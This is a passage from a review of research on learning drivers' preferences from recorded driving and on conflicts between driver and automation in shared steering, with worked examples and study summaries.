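The driver mostly chose the longer gap when they had a choice, but software that assumes they always had one infers that they prefer the shorter gap. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors about which options a person had, and finds that in the most extreme case a robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options a person had could favour the less harmful assumptions.

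Drivers also overlook things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people with limited attention in a simulated driving task with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person knew about everything on the course. To see how such a method would explain the behaviour, the researchers let it add a bonus for crossing ice and another for crossing ice between cones. An agent that learned a positive bonus would have a reason to seek out ice, even if the driver had crossed it only because they failed to notice it.

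Short-sightedness causes similar errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who plans no more than four steps ahead and heads for the only reward within that range. An algorithm that assumes the person looked further infers that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as a distant one, although the person never considered the distant one. In a simulated car and in randomly generated problems, inference was far less accurate when the algorithm wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it had the correct model of the irrational behaviour. An algorithm can therefore learn from an irrational driver if it has a good model of how the driver is irrational.

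### How accurate the model of the driver has to be

No model of a driver will be exact, and a nearly correct model may not lead to a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, a person's behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the algorithm to a very wrong reward. They consider such a person unlikely in practice, because the proof relies on behaviour that differs from the model at exactly the actions in the recordings.

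Their second result is more encouraging but needs an assumption, called log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, then raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Under this assumption,

E[‖w_inferred − w_true‖²] ≤ (2 / c) × D

The left side is the expected squared error in the weights. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error. In simple grid worlds and a lunar landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the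 model did not lead to large errors in the reward, including when they used recordings of real people.

They assumed that only one reward fits the data, which sets aside the ambiguity in the lorry example. They also measured the error in the weights, and a small error there can still change the agent's behaviour. If the driver keeps a 1-second gap 51% of the time, a slight error is enough to make the agent choose 2 seconds. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), Dragan said that log-concavity is probably not true of people, though it is almost true. She called the noisily rational model useful but "completely wrong".

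Learning the driver's biases as well as the driver's reward isn't enough when the software has to infer both from a single stream of behaviour, according to a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, cited by Skalse and Abate. The recordings of 1-second gaps, for instance, could come from a driver who likes short gaps or from one who wants longer gaps but misjudges distance. If the algorithm favours simple explanations, some of its possible solutions will always be useless.

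### Drivers who settle for acceptable

The noisily rational driver tries to maximise a reward and sometimes fails. Melman and colleagues prefer to describe drivers as satisficing, based on work by Goodrich, Stirling and Boer in 2000. A satisficing driver accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Such a driver might be content with any gap between 1 and 2.5 seconds, and drift within that range as the traffic changes. The recordings would then show the limits of what the driver accepts, but the time spent at each gap would not show which gap they liked best.

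*Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) describes a related model, by Summala, in which drivers try to keep safety margins, smoothness of the ride, compliance with rules, and progress each within a comfort zone. The limits of these zones vary from person to person. When a traffic light turns yellow, for example, drivers tend to continue if stopping would require braking harder than 3 to 3.5 m/s².

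In 2020, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink built a working driver model based on the idea of acceptable risk. It represents the driver's perceived risk as a field over the road ahead, and the simulated driver changes speed or path when the risk becomes too high. Melman and colleagues, from the same research group, report that the model reproduced many known driver reactions to road width and oncoming traffic. In a test car, it also drove around a parked vehicle much as a human would.

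The agent's model of the driver affects what it does with the same recordings. An agent that assumes a maximising driver treats the 1-second gap as the one the driver likes best. If it assumes a satisficing driver, 1 second may be the shortest gap the driver will tolerate, in which case the agent can leave more room without making the driver uncomfortable.

Fitting a model to human data doesn't guarantee that it will drive sensibly. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) calibrated eight driver models and ran them on a simulated three-lane motorway. The data-driven models crashed and left the road far more often than the three rule-based ones. Two of the rule-based models never crashed, and the third had a crash rate of 0.06%.

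### Whether people want their own style

Even a perfect copy of someone's driving might not be what they want. Basu and colleagues tested this with 15 students aged between 18 and 31. Each used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a 9.6-mile simulated route of expressway and city streets. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route while the simulated car drove in four different styles. One style was aggressive and another defensive, both based on human demonstrations. The third was the participant's own driving from the first session, and the fourth was another participant's.

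The researchers did not tell participants that one of the styles was their own. In pilot tests, some people had recognised their own driving from the jerkiness caused by the simulator's sensitive steering and stiff brakes. The researchers therefore adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed the car's sideways movement on the expressway.

Participants rated each style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers calculated a defensiveness score from measurements such as time headway, braking distance and speed in turns. On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 rated another style above their own in at least one of the four tasks.

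The difference was significant in only two tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another car approached quickly in the next lane, and turning left at traffic lights. In a simpler lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving, because several of them had driven more defensively than the defensive car. One of these participants watched a replay of their own lane change and said, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

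Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. In each task, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the style they considered closest to their own, and the defensiveness of the two styles was strongly correlated (r = 0.86). But 46 to 67% misidentified their own style, and the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual driving was only 0.40.

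The study had 15 participants, all students from a narrow age range, so it can't show how common this preference is. Its statistical test also counted each task, and each tied favourite, as a separate observation. Answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, so the p-value probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, and someone who enjoyed a ride may have been more willing to call it their own style. The simulator gave no sensation of motion, which may have affected how fast the cars seemed. Participants also chose their favourite from only four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

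### Surveys and partial automation

A larger survey also found that people wanted a milder style. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drove and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive, and averaged the scores over six matching questions.

| Group | Own driving | Expected of the car |
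|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.482 | 0.381 |
| Women | 0.470 | 0.336 |
| Men | 0.497 | 0.439 |

The difference was significant overall and for both women and men, but Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference among people who trusted or somewhat trusted the technology. They conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. The evidence does not establish this, because a difference can exist without reaching significance in a smaller group.

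The survey supports Basu and colleagues less directly than it appears to. Its scores come from participants' descriptions of their own driving, and participants wanted a car to drive more mildly than they thought they did. In the simulator, people mostly preferred the style they thought was their own. The difference may come from the method, since the survey participants had to imagine a car that many of them distrusted, while the students in the simulator had just experienced the rides they were rating.

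Delmas and colleagues also found that trust mattered. They gave 103 people in France written scenarios about a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. For each scenario, participants gave the speed at which they would drive and the speed they would prefer for the car. On motorways the averages were 118 and 114 km/h, and on secondary roads 79 and 76 km/h. The preferred speed was related to trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, by

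speed difference in km/h = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

People with the lowest trust wanted the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they would drive themselves, while those with the highest trust wanted it to go at almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained only about 15% of the variation between people, and nobody in the study experienced the speeds they chose.

Most of the earlier studies that Delmas and colleagues review found instead that people usually prefer automation that drives like them. In one of these, a 2016 study by Griesche and colleagues, participants rode in a Level 2 car on a motorway with two lanes in each direction. They preferred their own overtaking style to artificial alternatives, especially when another car was approaching in the left lane at 160 km/h. The choice of alternatives may explain part of the disagreement with Basu and colleagues, whose defensive style came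 from a human driver. A person might prefer their own style to an artificial one and still prefer a calmer human driver's style to their own.

Delmas and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which younger people preferred a familiar driving style, while older people, whose own driving had slowed with age, preferred an unfamiliar, faster one. An agent that always drove a little more cautiously than its owner would suit many of Basu's students but not these older drivers.

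*Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator study of Level 2 automation, which the driver has to supervise. Preferences depended on trust, the scenario and how aggressively the car drove, and were also correlated with pressing the brake. These results fit Basu and colleagues' finding that preferences change with the task.

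*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* compared partial automation with a more capable system that needed less intervention. Drivers preferred the more capable system, even though it changed lanes quite differently from how they did. This suggests matching a driver's style may be less important than designers assume, but the drivers may simply have liked having less to do.

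### What imitation is good for

Recent systems still start from the assumption that Basu and colleagues questioned. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *STAGE* that users of automated driving would expect it to closely resemble their own habits. But their system lets users enter a style value, so someone who wants a calmer style than their own can ask for it.

In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), Theiner, Hirt and colleagues use recordings of human driving only to help choose which styles to try first. The passenger then compares the results. In a simulation, this method found a suitable style faster than existing comparison-based methods and tried fewer unsuitable ones. Basu moved from demonstrations to asking people questions in her later thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*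 (2019).

Recordings remain the right evidence for predicting what a driver will do. An agent needs a model that includes the driver's bad habits to anticipate that the driver is about to pull out too close to a lorry. But the agent should not use that model as its goal. A driver who habitually keeps a 1-second gap may not want the car to do the same. To find out, the agent needs evidence other than the driver's ordinary driving, such as a correction or a choice between two ways of following the car ahead.

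## Conflicting control when driver and agent pursue different goals

When a driver and an agent share the steering but have different goals, the car may follow neither one's plan, even if both plans are safe.

### Two safe commands that cancel out

Suppose a pallet has fallen in the middle lane of a motorway, and the lanes on both sides are empty. On a scale from −1 (as far right as the wheel turns) to +1 (as far left), the driver steers +0.6 and the agent −0.4. Either command alone would take the car around the pallet. But if the agent has a weight of 0.6 and the driver has the remaining 0.4, the car carries out the weighted average:

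0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0

The car goes straight ahead and hits the pallet.

Changing the agent's weight may not prevent a collision. The average command in this example is 0.6 minus the agent's weight, so if the car needs a command of at least 0.3 to either side to clear the pallet, it will hit the pallet at any weight between 0.3 and 0.9. At a weight of 0.6, steering harder to the left doesn't help either, because even with the wheel turned fully left, the average is only 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. The driver can avoid the pallet only by steering right with the agent.

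The alternative is to choose one of the two plans and carry it out in full. Both plans clear the pallet, but the car has to keep to its choice. If it compares the plans ten times a second and takes the one with the higher score, it could alternate between left and right when the scores are close, and again go roughly straight ahead. Choosing one plan also overrules the other side completely, so if the agent's plan is chosen, the car goes right even though the driver is steering left.

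Averaging works when both plans pass the pallet on the same side. Commands of +0.6 and +0.4 give +0.48, which also clears it. In simulations of overtaking, *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes conflicts in which the driver and the assistance plan different manoeuvres from conflicts in which both plan to overtake but along different paths. Averaging two overtaking paths usually gives a third path between them, but averaging a plan to overtake a lorry with a plan to stay behind it may leave the car halfway into the oncoming lane.

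### Steering as a game

A driver who meets resistance may push harder, and so may an agent that is steering towards a target. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, can describe where this leads. Let y be the car's sideways position, with left positive, and suppose that it is the sum of the driver's push and the agent's:

y = u_H + u_A

The driver wants the car at position a, and the agent wants it at position b. (Here a is a position, not the blending weight.) Each side minimises its squared distance from its target plus r times its squared effort:

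driver's cost = (y − a)² + r u_H²

agent's cost = (y − b)² + r u_A²

The driver's cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to u_H is zero, which means 2(y − a) + 2r u_H = 0. The same step for the agent gives a matching equation, so

u_H = (a − y) / r and u_A = (b − y) / r

Adding the two pushes gives y = (a + b − 2y) / r, and therefore

y = (a + b) / (2 + r)

This result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can lower its own cost by changing only its own push.

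Suppose the penalty on effort is small, with r = 0.1. If the driver and agent both aim for +1, the car ends up at 0.95 and each applies an effort of about 0.48. If the driver aims for +1 and the agent aims for −1, each applies an effort of 10, about 21 times as much, and the car does not move sideways.

Each side's cost in this deadlock is 11. If both let go, the car would stay in the same place and each side's cost would be only 1. But it is dangerous for only one side to let go. If the driver relaxes while the agent is pushing to the right with an effort of 10, the formula puts the car at −10, ten times as far to the right as the agent's target. An agent that had expected no resistance would have pushed with an effort of only 0.91.

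The car may also swing from side to side before it reaches the deadlock. Suppose the driver and the agent take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last push. The driver starts with 0.91 to the left, and the agent responds with 1.74 to the right. The driver then raises the push to 2.49, and the agent to 3.17. As the forces grow, the car's swings shrink from 0.91 on the left to 0.83 on the right, then to 0.75 on the left and 0.68 on the right.

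A motor doesn't tire, so effort may count less for the agent than for the driver. If r is 0.05 for the agent and still 0.1 for the driver, the driver pushes with an effort of 13.2 and the car still ends up 0.32 to the right. If the agent's push is capped at 5, the driver pushes with 5.45 and the car moves 0.45 to the left. Designers of real systems use such limits. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) describes a simulator experiment at the University of Tokyo that capped the motor's torque (its turning force) at 5 newton metres so that drivers could always override it.

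The game leaves out a lot, including the time a real car takes to move sideways, the agent's ability to reduce its push as the car moves, and the possibility that the driver gives up on passing the lorry. The deadlock results from the assumption that neither side ever changes its target.

### Forms of conflict at the wheel

Opposed steering is the most common form in the experiments. Lane keeping assistance can cause it even when it works correctly, because the start of a lane change resembles drifting. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) reports a simulator experiment in which the motor's torque increased in the opposite direction just after the driver began a lane change. A similar conflict can occur at the pedals, and drivers in a 1996 study found it uncomfortable when an accelerator pedal pushed back against them.

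An override can also come too late or too abruptly. In the Delft experiment by George and colleagues, some participants said they had to readapt after abrupt takeovers in traded control. Others described mistimed manoeuvres, including a car that returned to its lane so early that it risked a crash. In that case, the driver and the automation had the same goal of returning to the lane and differed only in timing.

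The car may lurch suddenly when either the driver or the agent changes target or stops pushing. Nishimura and colleagues compared their own system with one that switched its target to the next lane when the car was less than 1.5 seconds from crossing the line. The motor's torque changed sharply at the switch. If a driver using such a system starts to pull out, sees a car coming and decides to stay, the motor may already be steering towards the next lane.

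There is less evidence of oscillation. Researchers usually look for it by counting steering reversals, when the wheel changes direction. Nishimura and colleagues found slightly fewer reversals per second with assistance than without it. However, one Delft participant described erratic movements away from the planned path, which could occur when the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's.

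### How researchers measure conflict

In *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts* (2018), Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues count a conflict whenever the driver's torque and the motor's have opposite signs. George and colleagues count only opposed torques above 0.2 newton metres and multiply the two torques, so stronger opposition scores higher.

Nishimura and colleagues also account for the car's movement by multiplying the driver's torque and the motor's torque each by the car's sideways speed, then averaging each product over a short period. The average is positive when the torque pushes the way the car is moving. If the driver's average is positive and the motor's is clearly negative, the driver is steering the car while the system resists, a state they call "driver-led uncooperative".

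The table shows the three measures applied to invented torques. Torques are in newton metres, with left positive, and the car moves left at a steady 0.4 m/s.

| Driver | Motor | Opposite signs | Size of the product | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −0.5 | Conflict | 0.5 | Driver, with the motor resisting |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | Conflict | 0 | Driver, with no clear resistance |
| −1.0 | +2.0 | Conflict | 2.0 | Motor |

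All three cases look the same from the signs alone. The other measures exclude the second case, where the forces are so small that the driver may not notice them.

In the third case, the motor is turning the wheel to the left against the driver's hands. The driver may be fighting it, or may only be holding on while the wheel pulls their arms along. A torque sensor at the wheel can't distinguish the two, because the arms push back either way. Nishimura and colleagues note that telling them apart would require measuring the driver's muscle force. An agent that learns from torque alone could therefore mistake a relaxed driver for one who disagrees.

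### Assistance that yields

Nishimura and colleagues used their measure to make lane keeping assistance yield to the driver. When the driver leads and the motor resists, the system weakens its torque. Once the assistance falls to 30% of its normal strength or less, the system treats the conflict as a sign that the driver intends to change lanes and starts to guide the car towards the centre of the next lane.

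Nishimura and colleagues tested this on a desktop simulator in two scenarios, with five men aged 22 or 23 in each. The car drove at a fixed 60 km/h and the participants had to pass slower vehicles. In the longer scenario, the assistance reduced the typical distance from the lane centre on straight stretches from 34 to 19 centimetres. During lane changes, the drivers' peak torque averaged 2.3 newton metres with the yielding system and 1.8 without any assistance, so the system still resisted a little before it gave way. They consider the assisted lane changes about as smooth as manual ones, and say more participants are needed. They did not test ordinary lane keeping assistance that never yields, so the experiment can't show how much conflict the method removed.

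Scholtens and colleagues tried to prevent the conflict instead. Their 16 participants, aged 23 to 28, drove through simulated bends at a fixed 86 km/h. An older controller guided the car towards the centreline of the road, with a look-ahead time of 0.7 seconds. People don't follow the centreline exactly in bends, so they often had to push against the controller. The new controller guided the car along a path modelled on the average of the same participants' unassisted driving. It also turned the wheel for the bend in advance, whereas the older one only corrected errors.

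With the new controller, driver and controller applied opposing torques 2.3 times less often, and the drivers' torque was 3.2 times lower. The older controller had made drivers work harder in right-hand bends than they did without assistance. Yet the participants' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the new controller, the old one and manual driving. Sixteen people may be too few to detect a moderate difference in ratings. Drivers may also not have minded the conflicts much, since both controllers were also steering the car around the bend. The experiment gives no evidence about conflicts in which a driver wants to overtake while the agent keeps the car behind.

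Researchers can also adjust the strength of the guidance, known as the level of haptic authority. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) describe a trade-off in which stronger guidance improves performance but drivers prefer weaker guidance. As a compromise, Abbink and Mulder (2009) strengthened the guidance only when the car was far from the lane centre, but Zwaan and colleagues report that this increased the conflict torques and left no room for satisficing. For example, a driver who moved over to leave room for a cyclist would feel more resistance, despite having a good reason to be off-centre.

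Two studies used sensors on the driver's forearm to measure muscle activity and adjust the steering guidance's authority to match. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), drivers steered with less torque when the adaptive guidance reduced its authority. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) had 18 people make double lane changes, attentively and while distracted. In both states, adaptive guidance led to a lower workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane than fixed guidance or manual driving. Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the fixed guidance. This helps if the guidance is steering where they want to go, but drivers who loosen their grip because they are distracted have not agreed to the agent's plan.

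### The case for haptic shared control

These experiments mostly try to improve haptic shared control. Researchers disagree about whether cars should use it at all, even within one research group. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) published a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

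Abbink argues that drivers should stay physically involved as long as they are responsible for catching the automation's errors. With traded control, drivers mostly watch, which makes them lose track of the situation and react late. With haptic shared control, they continuously feel which way the automation is steering. They can follow or correct it without switching it off, using the same fast reflexes as in walking or cycling. The automation could also learn from these corrections and adjust its path.

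In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. The participants with haptic shared control kept the car in its lane, while all of those who had left the steering to the automation drove off the road.

When driver and agent share control of the wheel, the driver can notice a conflict between their goals early. A driver who starts to pull out from behind a lorry and feels the wheel resist learns at once that the agent is trying to stay behind it. In a traded-control system, the driver may learn this only from what the car does. But even with shared control, the driver can't tell from the resistance alone whether the agent has detected a motorcycle or gives overtaking a low score.

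### The case for traded control

De Winter replies that haptic guidance brings small benefits in tasks that machines already do better than people. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre without assistance and 7.4 with it. But if the agent plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay, or the reverse, they will apply opposing torques to the wheel. Software that predicts the driver's intentions could reduce such conflicts, but no prediction is perfect. He also cites a 2017 study in which drivers trusted adaptive cruise control more than lane keeping assistance, which applies torque to the wheel, partly because the lane keeping assistance was uncomfortable.

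He also doubts that drivers can rely on the forces to know what the system is doing. When the driver follows the agent's path closely, the forces may be too small to feel, and the driver can't tell whether the assistance is on.

De Winter's strongest evidence concerns emergencies. In a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, automation steered to avoid a pedestrian. To test the effect of errors, the researchers also made it steer into oncoming traffic in some trials. De Winter assumes that real automation would steer correctly in 99% of emergencies and wrongly in 1%, and applies the study's crash rates to 1,000 emergencies:

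| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong haptic guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak haptic guidance | 228 |

Nearly all the collisions with haptic guidance come from emergencies in which the automation steered correctly. The totals imply that drivers crashed in about 5% of those cases with strong guidance and 22% with weak guidance, because they did not follow it fully. De Winter adds that automation alone would still cause fewer crashes than haptic guidance if it were right only 75% of the time. If this applies to strong guidance too, drivers with strong guidance must have crashed in at least about 86% of the trials in which it was wrong. In that case, most drivers could not overrule guidance that was strong enough to prevent most human errors.

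This is good evidence for automatic steering in emergencies, but it provides little evidence about differences in goals because the drivers in the simulator also wanted to avoid the pedestrian. The steering wheel was also disconnected while the automation steered alone, so those drivers could not have overruled it. Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act only when a person no longer can. De Winter accuses him of removing a counterexample to his own claim.

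### Where the two sides agree

Petermeijer finds gaps in Abbink's and De Winter's arguments. Abbink has little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved, and a driver may hold the wheel for hours while thinking about something else. De Winter's claim that people cause nearly all accidents partly reflects the law, which holds the driver responsible when the car works as designed.

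Petermeijer suggests choosing between traded control, haptic shared control and manual steering according to how complex the surroundings are and how much time the driver would have to take over. Traded control suits simple roads where the automation can warn the driver well in advance. The Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system of 2021, for example, worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and gave ten seconds' notice. Haptic shared control suits more complex surroundings, where the automation may fail unexpectedly and the driver has to correct it quickly. In the most complex traffic, such as a busy city centre, the driver would have to steer alone. This is a hypothesis, and the curves that illustrate it do not come from measurements.

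A difference in goals doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it can arise on an empty road with automation that works perfectly. In another 2022 study, Petermeijer and colleagues created a mild version on a test track, where the car followed a path that took it close past a parked vehicle. They compared traded control with haptic shared control, using the same algorithm for both. In traded control, drivers switched the automation off when they took over. In haptic shared control, they could correct the path and keep the assistance, but they had to push against the wheel. De Winter and colleagues expect both to be annoying, though the drivers on the test track preferred haptic shared control. Those drivers wanted a little more room, whereas a driver who wants to pass a lorry would have to resist the motor for longer and might prefer to switch it off.

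### The 2026 study of meaningful human control

Few studies have directly compared haptic shared control with traded control. George and colleagues did so in the Delft experiment with the undetected motorcyclist. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove about 1.4 km per trial on a country road. They controlled only the steering. The car kept to 50 km/h and the other traffic to 40, so participants repeatedly had to overtake through the oncoming lane. After one manual trial, each participant drove four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. The researchers had told them that the automation might make detection errors and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

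The table shows how traded control differed from haptic shared control, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Traded compared with haptic | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | +1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Driver's maximum torque | +0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time-to-collision with the motorcyclist | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Conflict between torques | −0.10 | 0.42 |
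| Steering reversals | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With haptic shared control, drivers responded sooner, applied a lower peak force and kept a longer time-to-collision. This supports Abbink's claim that drivers who stay involved recover better. Conflict was about the same in both modes, although the researchers had expected haptic shared control to reduce it.

Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In traded control, they counted a reaction when the driver pushed hard enough to take authority from the automation, while in haptic shared control they counted one as soon as opposed torques appeared. A driver who was already steering slightly against the motor could therefore have registered a reaction before noticing the motorcyclist. The number of takeovers has a similar problem, since every new moment of opposed torque counted as a takeover in haptic shared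 control. Time-to-collision is the safer comparison because it has the same definition in both modes, and it shows the smallest of the four significant differences. George and colleagues also point out that they used basic versions of both modes. Their traded control, for instance, gave no sound when the driver needed to take over.

After each trial, participants rated their experience from 1 to 10. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the measurements, but confirmed only the one between conflict and feeling less understood. Another link was significant but opposite to the prediction, with drivers who reacted later feeling more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may give drivers a stronger sense of control. A driver's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that they could have intervened in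 time.

Conflict may even have increased that feeling. In an exploratory analysis, drivers in haptic shared control reported more control in trials with more conflict. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so this may be a chance result. If the effect is real, removing all resistance from the wheel might also remove the driver's experience of overruling the car.

In the same kind of analysis, haptic shared control received higher ratings for control, cooperation, safety and trust. In written comments, participants liked gentle corrections that matched what they were trying to do, and some found the forces in traded control more invasive. But one participant said that haptic shared control had forced them into certain moves and that they felt less responsible as a result, although the driver would still have been legally responsible for those moves.

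In all of these trials, the driver was right and the automation was wrong. George and colleagues leave the reverse case, such as when the car detects a vehicle in the driver's blind spot, to future research. In that situation, the low resistance that helped drivers avoid the motorcyclist would also make it easier for them to steer into the other vehicle.

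## How drivers change their behaviour in response to assistance

In most of the shared-steering experiments described so far, the researchers fixed the car's speed. Drivers could steer with or against the motor, but they could not respond to its help by going faster. On a real road, they can go faster, follow more closely or look away. Such changes may offset some of the safety that the assistance adds. They also change the behaviour that a learning agent is trained on.

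### Disuse, misuse and behavioural adaptation

Drivers may reject useful assistance (disuse), for instance by permanently switching off lane keeping because it once resisted a lane change. They may also rely on assistance too much (misuse), for instance by reading messages while a Level 2 car steers.

The broader term, behavioural adaptation, covers any behaviour that follows a change to the road, the vehicle or its users and that the people who made the change did not intend. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) takes this definition from a 1990 OECD report. Under this definition, the behaviour can be harmless or even useful. The 2020 position paper by Melman and colleagues uses the term only for changes in behaviour that undo the benefits of the assistance.

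Norwegian research in the 1990s found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely than taxis without them. The evidence on adaptive cruise control is mixed. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite two studies in which drivers using it paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards. In a third, drivers changed neither their speed nor their time headway. In a fourth, they did no more unrelated tasks than before but still reacted late in critical situations.

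### Theories of a constant level of risk

Several theories propose that drivers make these changes to keep some quantity roughly constant. In Wilde's risk homeostasis theory (1982), the quantity is the risk the driver feels. When a road or a car feels safer, the driver speeds up until the felt risk returns to its usual level. In Fuller's theory (2005), the quantity is the difficulty of the driving task. A third theory goes back to Gibson and Crooks, who wrote in 1938 that drivers try to stay in the middle of a "field of safe travel", the space their car can move through without hitting anything. Later researchers expressed this as a safety margin in seconds.

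Suppose that felt risk is proportional to speed v, with a constant k, and that steering guidance cuts it by 10% at any speed. A driver who keeps felt risk constant then chooses a new speed for which

0.9 × k × v_new = k × v_old, which gives v_new = v_old / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 v_old

The driver goes 11% faster, at 100 km/h instead of 90. The actual danger may still rise, since the car has 23% more energy to lose in a crash and the guidance doesn't shorten its braking distance. The 11% figure assumes that felt risk is proportional to speed. If felt risk grew with the square of speed, the same guidance would raise speed by only about 5%.

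### Speeding under haptic steering guidance

Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let 24 drivers aged 23 to 52 choose their own speed in a simulator. The car was 1.8 metres wide and the winding lane was 2.2 metres wide, so a centred car had 20 centimetres on each side between it and a row of cones. The route was 13.9 km long and had no other traffic. The researchers asked participants to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible, and gave no advice about speed.

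Each participant drove the route four times, in varying order. One drive had no guidance, and another had continuous guidance towards the lane centre. The other two used designs that the researchers hoped would prevent speeding. The first gave the same continuous guidance up to 125 km/h, then reduced it steadily until it disappeared at 130. Between those speeds, the motor's torque was

torque = normal torque × (130 − v) / 5

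so a driver at 127 km/h felt 60% of the usual force. The second design steered only when it predicted that the car would be more than 20 centimetres from the lane centre, much as lane keeping assistance does.

The table gives the averages. Time to line crossing is how long the car would take to leave the lane at its current speed and steering angle. The table gives its median over each drive.

| Guidance | Speed (km/h) | Time above 125 km/h | Time beyond the cones | Workload (0 to 100) | Time to line crossing |
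|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 48 | 1.32 s |
| Continuous | 113.3 | 23.8% | 3.4% | 33 | 1.89 s |
| Fading from 125 km/h | 106.4 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 33 | 2.09 s |
| Near the lane edge only | 108.3 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 42 | 1.36 s |

With continuous guidance, drivers went about 7% faster than without it, but they used only part of the help for speed. They also spent half as much time beyond the cones and had more time before they would leave the lane, so by those measures they drove more safely too.

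Melman and colleagues still consider the extra speed a risk, because the guidance may fail or be unable to handle a road. They ended the route with a bend that the car could not take at more than about 125 km/h. Lane keeping there did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the two drivers who ran widest, by 1.4 and 0.6 metres from the lane centre, both had continuous guidance. One had entered the bend at 135 km/h. Two drivers are too few to establish a pattern, but in an earlier simulator study by Petermeijer and colleagues, drivers whose guidance failed just before a bend swung the wheel dangerously.

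The fading guidance kept speed close to the unassisted level while preserving the benefits for lane keeping and workload. Drivers liked it about as much as the continuous version. During the measured drive, 14 of the 24 stayed below 125 km/h throughout and so never felt the guidance fade. Knowing that they would lose it at higher speeds was apparently enough to keep them from driving faster. But the experimenter had explained the design beforehand and encouraged everyone to exceed 130 km/h at least once in a practice run, so a car buyer who never reads about the feature may respond differently.

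The evidence for guidance near the lane edge is weaker, because drivers' average speed under it did not differ significantly from their average speed under either no guidance or continuous guidance.

According to the 2020 position paper, reducing assistance above the speed limit "subconsciously" led drivers to settle near that limit. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the range of 125 to 130 km/h came from pilot runs rather than a legal limit, and the 2017 paper leaves open whether drivers responded consciously. The experiment also did not test a threshold close to drivers' usual speed, where many more drivers would have to choose between keeping the guidance and driving faster. A drawback of this remedy is that a driver who speeds anyway loses help with steering. Melman and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is acceptable in real traffic is open to debate.

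### Testing three theories of speed choice

The speeding experiment fits the idea that drivers keep felt risk constant, but it did not measure felt risk. In *What determines drivers' speed?*, Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018) compared the three theories in a single simulator experiment, which they call a conceptual replication of three earlier studies.

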